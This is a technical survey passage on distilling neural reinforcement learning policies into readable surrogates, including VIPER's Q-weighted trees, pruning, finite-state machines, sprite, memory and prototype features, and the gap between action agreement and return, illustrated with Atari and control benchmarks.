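DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the tree and the neural policy. In Pong, a wrong move usually matters little while the ball is travelling away, but it can lose the point as the ball arrives. A small tree can make only a limited number of distinctions, and DAgger may waste them on states where the action chosen makes little difference.

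Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which uses the teacher's Q-values to measure what a disagreement costs. Let V(s) be the expected return if the teacher plays from state s onwards. If the surrogate π̂ chooses one action in s and the teacher then takes over, the loss is

ℓ(s, π̂) = V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))

This is 0 if the two agree. The expected losses over all the states in the surrogate's own episode add up exactly to the return it gives up:

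return of teacher − return of surrogate = expected Σ ℓ(sₜ, π̂), summing over all steps t

To see why, we can let the surrogate play the first few steps of an episode and the teacher play the rest. Each extra step the surrogate plays lowers the expected return by the loss at that step, until the surrogate plays the whole episode.

VIPER grows its trees with CART, a standard algorithm that starts with all the examples in one group. CART tries splits on each feature at each threshold, such as "ball height below 40", keeps the one that leaves the actions on each side most uniform, and then repeats this within each new group. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's examples with action k.

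Instead of changing CART to use the new loss, Bastani and colleagues change how often each state appears in the data. Its weight is the most that a single wrong action could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a

If two states both have V = 10, but the lowest Q-value is 9.9 in state A and 0 in state B, their weights are 0.1 and 10, so VIPER draws B 100 times as often as A. Misclassifying B therefore counts 100 times as much as misclassifying A when CART chooses its splits.

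The full algorithm combines this weighting with DAgger:

1. Start with an empty dataset and the teacher as the current policy.
2. Play M episodes with the current policy, and add every state to the dataset with the teacher's action.
3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, with probabilities proportional to w(s).
4. Train a tree on it with CART, and make the tree the current policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N trees, and return the best one in validation.

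For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used N = 80 and M = 10. If the teacher outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, VIPER uses their logarithms. The weights then depend on how low a probability the teacher gives an action, which may not match how much reward the action would lose.

Bastani and colleagues prove a performance bound for the weighted version of DAgger, but the bound requires a convex loss. Decision trees don't have one, so VIPER is a heuristic without that guarantee.

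The weight also assumes that every mistake is the worst possible one. In the Breakout frame above, staying put instead of moving left loses 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5, but VIPER counts it as 4.6 − 3.7 = 0.9. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, changed the tree-growing algorithm so that each wrong action has its own cost. Their method, Dpic, minimises

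Σ [V(s) − Q(s, tree(s))] + α × (number of disagreements)

where the second term keeps a small tree from drifting too far from the teacher's behaviour.

Dpic learns only from the teacher's play. In Pong, with tree size limited to 80, it did about as well as VIPER, whose score fell from 21.0 to −7.6 when it was trained without the states its surrogate visited. Li and colleagues argue that the extra states DAgger adds can distort a tree because the teacher may never visit some of them, which matters if the tree is supposed to explain the teacher. By their measure of distance, Dpic's tree visited states closer to the teacher's than VIPER's tree did (0.087 against 0.345).

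### When agreement is a poor guide to return

Bastani and colleagues also construct a world in which the surrogate that matches its teacher more often gets far less reward. In a version with specific numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a row of positions numbered −9 to 9 and has 30 steps. It can go left, right or down. Going down works only at −8, where it leads to a reward of 30. The right end of the row gives a reward of 29.5, and the left end gives none. Trying an impossible action ends the episode without a reward.

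The teacher walks left to −8 and goes down. Compare two very simple surrogates:

| Surrogate | Agreement in the positions it visits | Return | Total loss ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.5 |

"Always left" makes only one mistake, but that mistake takes it past the exit. "Always right" disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but until the last move the teacher could still have turned back and collected the 30. The loss therefore correctly ranks "always right" above "always left", while agreement reverses the order because it only counts how often each policy matches the teacher.

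This is a good argument for the loss, but not for VIPER's resampling. Since an impossible action ends the episode, the lowest Q-value is 0 and w(s) is 30 at every position from −8 to 8. Resampling therefore leaves the proportions of these positions unchanged, and a learner choosing between these two surrogates would still pick "always left". Dpic's separate costs would avoid this if α were small.

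### How large are the trees?

Resampling did work well in Atari Pong, where the return is the difference in points and cannot exceed 21. Bastani and colleagues report the smallest tree that reached each return:

| Return | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

A perfect score takes six times as many nodes as a score of 20, which is only one point lower. A binary tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A reader can follow the path to any one action fairly quickly, because no tree in the comparison was more than 16 levels deep, but reading the whole policy would take much longer.

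Trees for other tasks had very different sizes. The tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart had 3 nodes, a single test with two outcomes. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

None of these trees takes images as input. The Pong teacher did, but its tree received symbolic state, consisting of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, because most verification needs a symbolic model of the environment. But the tree's small size depends on the pixels having already been converted into features.

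### What did Bastani and colleagues prove?

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce policies that a computer can verify. They could not prove that their Atari Pong tree never loses, because they had no formal model of how the game works. Instead, they built a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the ball bounces without friction. Five numbers describe each state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. For this version, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored a perfect 250.

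To prove that the paddle never misses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from each new position. The proof assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

Decision trees make such a claim easy to check. A tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each, and the ball and paddle move by linear rules. The claim therefore becomes a combination of linear inequalities, and a program called Z3 can search for a case that violates it.

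Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in this case or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained, so the tree never loses.

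The original network did not fail in the case that Z3 found, so VIPER had introduced the fault, and a perfect test score had not revealed it. The final proof applies only to the repaired tree or the longer paddle, and the network could still have faults of its own.

For Atari Pong, they checked how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes, a weaker property that doesn't require a model of the game. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network with the same symbolic inputs, a leading verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The image-based teacher, a different network, would be much harder to verify.

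### Soft trees and programs

CART grows trees that test one feature at a time, which makes it hard to represent a policy that depends on comparing two features. For example, moving a paddle towards a ball depends on whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, wherever the two are. A tree that tests their positions separately can only approximate this comparison, using many splits.

An oblique tree can test a combination of features, such as "ball position minus paddle position is less than −3". *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which turns a neural policy into an oblique tree and writes it as a program that people can edit. The paper reports that these programs match the neural policies they imitate. An earlier method, from 2018, also searched for programs to imitate a network, but Bastani and colleagues note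 that it did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole.

A soft decision tree, a design by Frosst and Hinton, goes further. Each node combines all the inputs x and outputs a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, w and b are learned, and a larger β pushes the probability closer to 0 or 1. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. Because the branch probabilities change smoothly, gradient methods can train the whole tree.

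In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues compared soft and ordinary trees on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The only inputs are the car's position and speed. The best soft tree had five levels and 190 parameters, compared with 1,419 parameters for the teacher. Ordinary trees with at least seven levels matched or slightly beat the teacher, and the seven-level tree had 330 parameters.

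Soft trees lose this size advantage when the input is an image. Each inner node needs one weight per input value, so a five-level tree that takes the usual stack of four Atari frames would need about 875,000 weights in its inner nodes. A user could display each inner node's weights as a picture, but would then have to interpret 31 pictures and how they combine.

### Finite-state machines from agents with memory

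A tree decides from the current state alone, so it is a poor match for an agent with memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such agents into finite-state machines instead. The machine is always in one of a limited number of internal states, each of which has a fixed action. A table gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation:

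hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, oₜ)

Koul and colleagues studied Atari agents that received one 80×80 image at a time. They inserted two small networks into each trained agent, one for the image features and one for the memory. Each network compresses its input into a code containing only the values −1, 0 and 1, then reconstructs the input from that code. If the agent's behaviour changed, the researchers trained the combined network to match the original action probabilities again. They then let the agent play, recorded which codes followed which, and merged codes that had the same effect.

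The table shows the highest-scoring machine for each game, and the smallest where several tied.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Internal states | Observation codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |

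The structure of these machines shows things about the agents that would be hard to learn from a heatmap. The Freeway and Bowling machines have only one observation code, so their actions don't depend on the screen. In Freeway the agent always moves up, and in Bowling it plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop.

In Pong, the next action depends only on the current image, so the agent makes no real use of its memory. A single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the agent apparently won every point without tracking the ball's direction. This fits with what Greydanus and colleagues had suspected earlier, that their Pong agent was exploiting the game's predictability.

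The lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the codes reproduced badly. After clearing the first wall in Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine didn't press it and ran out of time.

These surrogates work from images only because the agent's own layers still turn each image into a code. The machine does not show what observation code 7 looks like, and Koul and colleagues left that question to later work. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) found that merging can combine internal states with different meanings. It recommends starting from the unmerged machine and simplifying it more cautiously, so that the points where the policy makes a real choice remain visible.

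### How much return does a smaller surrogate lose?

The largest comparison is by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 surrogates of four kinds: ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear policies and very small neural networks. DAgger clearly beat plain copying on the simple control tasks and simulated robots where they tried both. On Atari games, they compared only DAgger and VIPER's weighted version of it, and the weighted version did better.

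Kohler and colleagues compared these different models by translating each one into plain Python with every operation written out. They used the size of the program to estimate the effort of reading all of it, and the time to compute an action to estimate the effort of working out one decision. The two measures can rank models differently, because a large tree uses only one path for each action. A small neural network can even be simpler than a tree when measured by size.

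No type of surrogate had the best balance on every task. A small network did best for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best for Pong. Making a surrogate smaller did not always reduce its return. The number of inputs mattered a great deal. Some fairly simple surrogates solved Pong, which had 20 input numbers, but none solved Seaquest, which had 180. Pong counted as solved at a score of 14 out of a possible 21. The evidence on Atari is also thin, because only about 400 of the 40,000 surrogates were for Atari games, and the trees among them had at most 256 leaves.

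Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, grew a large tree with up to 1,024 leaves and then cut it back. They compared three methods. One limits the tree's depth, and another stops splitting groups in which nearly all the examples have the same action. The third, DACP, counts how often the policy visits each node during play and removes the least visited ones in batches. It then runs the smaller tree. If the return has dropped too far, DACP restores the batch and tries each half separately.

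DACP did best in most tasks, probably because a rarely visited node can still be vital, and only playing the game shows this. These are some of its results for a spacecraft with continuous controls:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 | 83% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78% |

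The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 121, so performance doesn't fall steadily with pruning. Chance may explain part of the difference, though, because returns vary so much between episodes. On harder tasks, the trees did much worse than the teacher even before pruning. For half-cheetah, the initial tree's return was 5,023, compared with the teacher's 8,898.

DACP accepts a pruning step if the tree maintains its return, without checking whether the tree still chooses the same actions as its teacher. Pruning can therefore produce a small policy that performs well but imitates its teacher less closely. Even before pruning, one spacecraft tree had a return of 233 while its teacher had 149, so the two behaved differently. A high return therefore doesn't establish that a tree explains its teacher.

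Few of these experiments gave images to the surrogate:

| Work | Teacher's input | Surrogate's input | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Atari Pong | Images | Object features | Tree |
| Li and colleagues, Atari Pong | Images | Object features | Tree |
| Koul and colleagues, six Atari games | Images | Images, coded by the agent's own layers | Finite-state machine |
| Kohler and colleagues, four Atari games | Images | Object features | Trees, linear policies, small networks |
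| Dahlin and colleagues, MountainCar | Position and speed | Position and speed | Soft and ordinary trees |
| Ringer and Tokic, control tasks and robots | Physical measurements | Physical measurements | Tree |

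## What can a surrogate read when the agent sees only pixels?

A decision tree can take pixels as input because each pixel is a number that it can compare with a threshold. Liu, Sun and colleagues grew such a tree in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for an agent that played Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly between pillars. The tree had 1,007 leaves. Each test checked the brightness of one pixel, and a pixel has no fixed meaning in this game, as in Breakout.

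A readable surrogate therefore needs a step φ that turns the image into features before the tree uses them:

π̂(s) = tree(φ(s))

Only the tree is readable. If φ puts the ball in the wrong place or leaves it out, the tree cannot correct the error.

The choice of φ also limits how well any tree can copy the teacher. If two frames have the same features but the teacher acts differently in them, no tree can match both. The highest possible action agreement on a set of states D is

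(1 ÷ |D|) Σ max n(v, a), summing over all feature values v, with the maximum over all actions a

where n(v, a) is the number of states with features v in which the teacher chose a. The Amidar agent that Atrey and colleagues studied seemed to depend on the displayed score. Suppose φ records only the player and the enemies, and one arrangement of them occurs in 100 frames. If the agent goes up in 60 of these and right in the other 40, depending on the score, no surrogate can match more than 60.

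Even full agreement wouldn't prove that the features are complete, for the same reason as with the wolves and huskies.

### Filters over the whole input

Soft decision trees can work without a separate φ, because each node computes a weighted sum of the whole input. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a neural policy for a Mario game into a soft tree and inspected each node's weights, which they treat as a filter. Nowé, a co-author of that work, explains in the slides *When RL and Control meet* (2025) that these filters show important regions of the state.

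A single filter can do a lot. In Breakout, the ball and the paddle have the same colour on a black background. Suppose the weights rise steadily from left to right across the open area where the ball moves, and fall from left to right along the paddle's row. With suitable scaling, the weighted sum is then proportional to

ball's horizontal position − paddle's horizontal position

so one node can tell whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. An ordinary tree would need many single-pixel tests for this. But a user who displayed the filter would see two smooth ramps, with nothing that looked like a ball. The filter would also have to ignore the rows of bricks, so it would lose the ball there.

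Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, note that converting a soft tree's nodes into ordinary tests makes them easier to read but sometimes greatly reduces performance.

The Mario task may also have been easier than learning from raw images. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) used the same benchmark, and the emulator gave its agent a 10×10 grid centred on Mario, with a number in each cell representing the object there. This allows rules such as "if there is a brick here and a red coin there, go right". If the 2019 agent received a similar grid, its soft tree didn't have to find objects in an image.

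### Grouping pixels into sprites

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, find objects automatically by colour. They use the term sprite for any connected group of pixels with the same colour:

1. Shrink the frame to 105×80 pixels and treat its most common colour as the background.
2. Pick a pixel of any other colour and collect all the pixels of that colour connected to it. This group is a sprite.
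3. Repeat until every pixel outside the background belongs to a sprite.
4. Record each sprite's position, and subtract its previous position to get its velocity.

The method needs no labels, but a feature does not always describe the same object. Space Invaders has many identical aliens, which the method sorts by position. If the player shoots one, the aliens after it move up a place in the order, so a feature that described one alien now describes another.

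Sieusahai and Guzdial also offer a proof that the sprites preserve all the information in a frame. The proof doesn't account for the background colour, which the algorithm identifies but doesn't store. The same sprites therefore produce the same features on a black background as on a blue one. If an agent in a racing game drove differently at night, this surrogate might be unable to represent why.

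The teachers were agents trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 13 Atari games. Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded 25 episodes of each game, with 0 to 24 idle steps at the start, and trained ordinary decision trees on four-fifths of the data at a time. They tested the trees on the remaining fifth and on five new episodes with 25 to 29 idle steps. They then repeated both tests in a version of each game that replaced the agent's chosen action with its previous one 25% of the time. In that version, the trees also received the previous action as a feature. The table shows action agreement for some of the games.

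| Game | Recorded episodes | New episodes | Recorded, with repeats | New, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 92.3% | 98.2% | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Star Gunner | 87.5% | 95.0% | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 99.0% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 66.9% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |

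Random repeats lowered agreement on the recorded episodes in 12 of the 13 games, probably because they led to more varied situations. Without repeats, agreement was higher on new episodes than on recorded ones in eight games, even though new episodes should also be harder. This is probably because these games are deterministic, so a few more idle steps may lead to almost the same play as before. The new episodes with repeats are a better test, and agreement on them ranged from 64.6% to 98.5%.

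The method's assumptions fail in Boxing because the boxers' moving arms produce many different sprites. Sieusahai and Guzdial also blame the lack of features for one object's position relative to another.

They used the default settings of a standard software library, which don't limit tree size, and they don't report how large the trees became. They do show the top three levels of the Breakout tree, where every test concerns the paddle. One pattern is to keep moving left if the paddle is already moving left. This predicts the agent's action well because the paddle's movement reflects the agent's recent choice to go left, but it doesn't explain why the agent made that choice.

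The Breakout tree also contains a third object besides the ball and the paddle. It appears when the two touch, because they have the same colour and the algorithm merges them into one sprite. This mistake is useful because it marks the moment of contact, but a user has to know about it to read the tree correctly.

### Do the agent and the surrogate use the same sprites?

Sieusahai and Guzdial recognised that a surrogate might choose the right action for the wrong reason. To test this, they trained a group of 100 trees for each game and used Shapley values to find the top 10% of sprites in a state. They made 800 altered versions of the state by replacing these sprites' features with values from other states, then chose the version that most reduced the surrogate's support for its original action. They consulted the agent only after making this choice. If the agent relied on the same sprites,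 its action should also change.

Across 200 states per game, the agent's action changed in 72% of cases on average. The figure was 92.5% in Breakout and 92.8% in Pong, but only 40.6% in Asterix. Sieusahai and Guzdial take the average as a sign that the agent and the surrogate make decisions similarly.

The test has no control in which sprites that the surrogate ranked as unimportant are replaced, so it is unclear how often the agent would have changed its action after any unusual rearrangement. The results are also almost uncorrelated with agreement on the recorded episodes (about −0.1 across the 13 games). Asterix had one of the highest agreement scores and the lowest score on this test, while Boxing had the lowest agreement and scored 86.0%.

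### Reading positions from the game's memory

An Atari game stores the positions of its objects in memory, so a program can look them up instead of finding them in the image. The tool OCAtari does this for many games. INTERPRETER, the method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, builds its oblique trees from OCAtari's lists of objects.

Each test can use the difference between two features, so the number of possible differences grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest's 172 features form 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the researchers ran out of memory on the games with the most features.

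With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teachers in six of eight Atari games and came close in the other two. Trees of the same size that tested only one feature at a time did much worse. However, the paper's appendix suggests that the Atari teachers also learned from object lists. If so, the result shows that a small tree can replace a network with the same input, but not that it can replace one that learned only from pixels.

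The programs are short enough to edit. The reward in Seaquest encourages agents to shoot enemies, not to bring rescued divers to the surface. The researchers added one line to a 32-node program to make the agent go up when it had a diver, and the share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The edited program plays the way they wanted but no longer copies the teacher.

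The Pong program shows how one feature can replace another. One of its six tests uses the height of the opponent's paddle, which has a 99.9% correlation with the height of the ball. With the ball's height substituted, the program played equally well, and it continued to play well in a modified game where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. The original test doesn't prove that the teacher relied on the opponent, because the correlation is so high that the tree could have picked either feature.

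Looking up object positions avoids image-processing mistakes, but someone still has to decide which objects to list. In the paper's examples, a Seaquest policy needs the oxygen bar to surface when air runs low, and a Ms. Pac-Man policy needs the maze walls, which some object detectors treat as background.

### Learning the features from images

Liu and colleagues trained a network to find the features itself. It divides each Flappy Bird frame into the background, the pillars and the bird, and describes each part with a few numbers. A decoder redraws the frame from these numbers, and training pushes each number to capture a separate property. A user can find out what a number means by varying it from its lowest to its highest value and watching how the redrawn image changes. One of the numbers for the bird represented its vertical distance from a pillar.

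Liu and colleagues also replaced CART's step-by-step choice of splits with a search that looks ahead and penalises large trees. Their trees predict the advantage of each action, not just which action the agent takes. This is the number of leaves in each case:

| Game | Pixels, CART | Learned features, CART | Learned features, new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 | 204 | 62 |
| Space Invaders | 705 | 375 | 76 |
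| Assault | 642 | 315 | 83 |

The smallest trees fitted the teacher's values at least as well as the pixel trees did. Better features account for only part of the reduction in tree size, since the search also made the trees much smaller. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned features are not guaranteed to have a clear meaning in every game.

### Comparing a frame with stored examples

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaces named features with examples. To explain why Mario should jump, its surrogate shows stored frames, called prototypes, in which the agent jumped over a pipe or a hole.

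Frames that look similar may require different actions, while a pipe and a hole look different but both require a jump. Ragodos and colleagues therefore train the part of the network that reads the image, the encoder f, in two stages. At first it learns to place frames close together if they occur at nearly the same time and the agent takes the same action in both. Then a further layer A adjusts the distances to help predict the agent's actions, with a penalty for changing them too much. The similarity between frame x and prototype p is

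sim(x, p) = exp(−0.05 × ‖A f(x) − p‖)

where p is a point in the same space as A f(x). The similarity is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Each action receives a score, which is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the prototypes, and the surrogate chooses the action with the highest score. During training, the method regularly moves each prototype to the nearest real frame, so that users can see an actual moment from the game.

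ProtoX learns from 30,000 recorded states and actions, without access to the agent or the game. Ragodos and colleagues compared it with an ordinary image network trained on the same data. They measured how often each surrogate agreed with the agent, both overall and at "flip points", where the agent's action differs from its previous one. The flip-point measure is useful because a surrogate can't succeed there just by repeating the last action.

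| Game | ProtoX, all states | ProtoX, flip points | Ordinary network, all states | Ordinary network, flip points | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% | 95% | 80% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 42 |
| Super Mario 1-1 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% | 17 |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 95% | 89% | 99% | 99% | 12 |

Using prototypes lowers agreement by a few points, and by more at some flip points. But there are few enough prototypes that it's practical to look through all of them.

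Ragodos and colleagues also tested VIPER with features extracted from the games. Its trees agreed with the agent in only 45% of states in Pong and 31% in Seaquest. This is weak evidence against trees, since Sieusahai and Guzdial's trees reached about 90% and 93% in the same games. Those trees, however, imitated different agents and had no depth limit. Pong also has pairs of buttons with the same effect, so a tree can make the same move as the agent and still be counted as disagreeing.

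ProtoX's main weakness is that its encoder is itself a neural network, so a user can see which frames it treats as similar but not why. In one experiment, Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumped and always ran into the first Goomba, a walking enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal frame to a stored frame from the start of the level, where the path was clear. The researchers covered parts of the stored frame to see what affected the similarity, found that only the sky seemed to matter, and concluded that the agent was looking only at the sky.

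That conclusion goes too far because the test examined ProtoX's encoder, which learned from the agent's actions without access to the agent's network. If the agent never reacts to Goombas, training does little to make ProtoX represent them, even if the agent's own network does.

Prototypes can also be puzzling when the reason for an action isn't visible. The Seaquest agent had learned to shoot at enemies before they appeared, so some prototypes show it firing at nothing.

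### Features from the agent's own network

A surrogate can also use features from the agent's own layers, as Koul and colleagues did for their finite-state machines. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trains trees and linear models on 16 such features. If all the information from the image has to pass through the layer they come from, the features include everything the agent uses. But like the observation codes in those machines, they don't have names, and a user learns no more from a test such as "feature 9 is above 0.4" than from a test on a pixel.

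The different sources of features compare as follows:

| Source of features | What determines the features | What the surrogate may miss | Use on camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters in a soft tree | Training | Patterns that a few weighted sums can't capture | Possible, but camera movement shifts every object |
| Sprites | A rule about colour | Background colour | Unsuitable without a better way to find objects |
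| Game memory | The people who write the list | Anything not on the list | Impossible without an object detector |
| Learned object features | Training, with people adding names later | Details the network doesn't encode | Possible in principle |
| Prototypes | The agent's recorded play | Differences the encoder ignores | Possible in principle |
| The agent's own layers | The agent's training | Little or nothing, depending on the layer | Possible wherever the agent works |

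Sprites are especially hard to extract from camera images because shading gives neighbouring pixels slightly different colours, so the algorithm could split one car into hundreds of sprites. Sieusahai and Guzdial already expected to need a better method for modern video games. An object detector could replace both sprites and game memory, but it would sometimes miss a pedestrian or put one in the wrong place, and the tree would use the wrong input as if it were correct. None of these experiments used camera images, so it is unknown how much such errors would reduce agreement.

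*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects human-readable concepts by how much they matter to decisions, and uses theory about grouping similar states to give performance guarantees. The method is designed for policies that use such concepts from the start, but it might also help choose features for a surrogate. It could not add a concept missing from the list of candidates.

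## Does a surrogate that acts like the agent explain the agent?

A surrogate can match its teacher in the actions it chooses, the return it earns, or the information it uses. If it chooses the same action as the teacher in every state the teacher visits, it also earns the same expected return. But even rare disagreements can lead to large differences in return. Matching the teacher's actions or return also does not show whether the surrogate uses the same information.

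### Rules about unnamed features

ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, is a good test case because they report both agreement and return for several agents. A trained agent first plays 1,000 episodes. For Atari games, a convolutional encoder turns each stack of frames into 16 numbers, which ReShap records with the agent's action. It then fits three surrogates to the record: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which scores every action and picks the one with the highest score. ReShap also calculates Shapley values for the features to describe the policy, but these don't affect the surrogates. All the training states come from the trained agent's own play, so unlike DAgger, ReShap gives the surrogates no examples of recovering from their own mistakes.

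In the tree for a Ms. Pac-Man agent, one path chooses action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. This path covers 76,141 of the recorded states, and the agent chose action 7 in 99.7% of them. The rule predicts the agent very well, but it doesn't show whether F13 responds to a ghost, a pellet or a corner of the maze.

Qian and colleagues also used a language model to generate a description of this path, which says that the agent chose action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while the other two features fell below theirs. This description only restates the inequalities, and it presents the tree's rule as the agent's reason. Qian and colleagues plan to use vision-language models to find features with a clear meaning. The trees they print are also cut to three levels, while the reported results come from the full trees, so a printed tree isn't the policy that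 produced those results.

In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the trees performed about as well as the agents they imitated, achieving 98.9% of the return of an agent trained with DQN and 102.7% of the return of one trained with PPO. Linear regression achieved almost no return because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. These numbers are only labels, so averaging actions 4 and 12 gives action 8, which may be an unrelated move.

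The A2C agents show that a surrogate can match an agent perfectly but explain little about it. In RoadRunner, the A2C agent chose action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states, so its surrogate tree is a single leaf with no tests. The tree describes the agent's behaviour correctly, but doesn't show why the network settled on this action or whether an unfamiliar frame would change it. Qian and colleagues rightly treat the A2C results as uninformative.

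### How a closer copy can earn less

ReShap's third environment, LunarLander, replaces images with eight physical measurements, including the spacecraft's position, velocity and angle, so the rules are easier to understand. For example, one path fires the main engine if the craft is descending fast enough and its rate of rotation is below a threshold. The table shows each surrogate's return as a share of its teacher's.

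| Teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78.0% of states, and logistic regression did so in 73.0%. But the tree earned less than half the agent's return, while logistic regression earned almost double the agent's return.

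VIPER's loss, V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s)), helps explain this, because its expected total over an episode is the teacher's return minus the surrogate's. If the teacher's return is R, the total is 0.544R for the tree and −0.984R for logistic regression. A negative loss means the surrogate's action was better than the teacher's, which can't happen if the teacher is optimal, but Qian and colleagues call this agent one of the weaker ones.

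Here Q has to be the true expected return, because by a DQN agent's own estimates no disagreement could ever be an improvement.

Suppose that the teacher's return is 100 and each surrogate meets 100 states. These invented figures come close to the real percentages:

| Surrogate | Agreements | Harmless disagreements | Other disagreements | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 78 | 20 | 2 that cost 27 points each | 46 |
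| Logistic regression | 73 | 20 | 7 that gain 14 points each | 198 |

Qian and colleagues don't trace the difference to particular states, so the real mix may be quite different. The surrogates also visit different states from the teacher, and a small error early in a descent can lead to a crash the teacher never came close to. When the teacher is weak, percentages can also make a result look better than it is. If the DQN agent averaged 60 points, 198.4% of its return would be only 119.

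A mathematical guarantee doesn't help much at these levels of agreement. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which turns policies into rules in the programming language Prolog, proves that a surrogate loses at most

2R_max ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε is the share of disagreements in the states the teacher visits and R_max is the largest possible reward in a single step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the limit is 200R_max. But every return lies between −100R_max and 100R_max, so no two policies can differ by more than that anyway. The guarantee is therefore empty once the surrogate disagrees in 1% of states.

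The paper also notes that a teacher that samples its actions from probabilities may do better or worse than one that always takes the most probable action. Part of a difference in return between the teacher and the surrogate may therefore come from how actions are chosen, not from the surrogate's errors.

Agreement can also depend on how strictly researchers define a match. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, report 78.3% agreement for a tree with 100 leaves, almost the same as for the LunarLander tree. Agreement rises to 99.9% when they count a match within the top three actions.

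Low agreement can still be a useful warning. Dahlin and colleagues trained kernel machines, which compare a new frame with stored examples, to copy agents that drove a car around a track from images. Surrogates with agreement of up to about 60% couldn't drive usefully, while those with perfect agreement matched the agent's return. But the car always started from rest at the same point, and the researchers randomly split frames from a few episodes between training and testing. The test frames were probably nearly identical to the training frames, so perfect agreement doesn't show that the surrogate would work in other situations.

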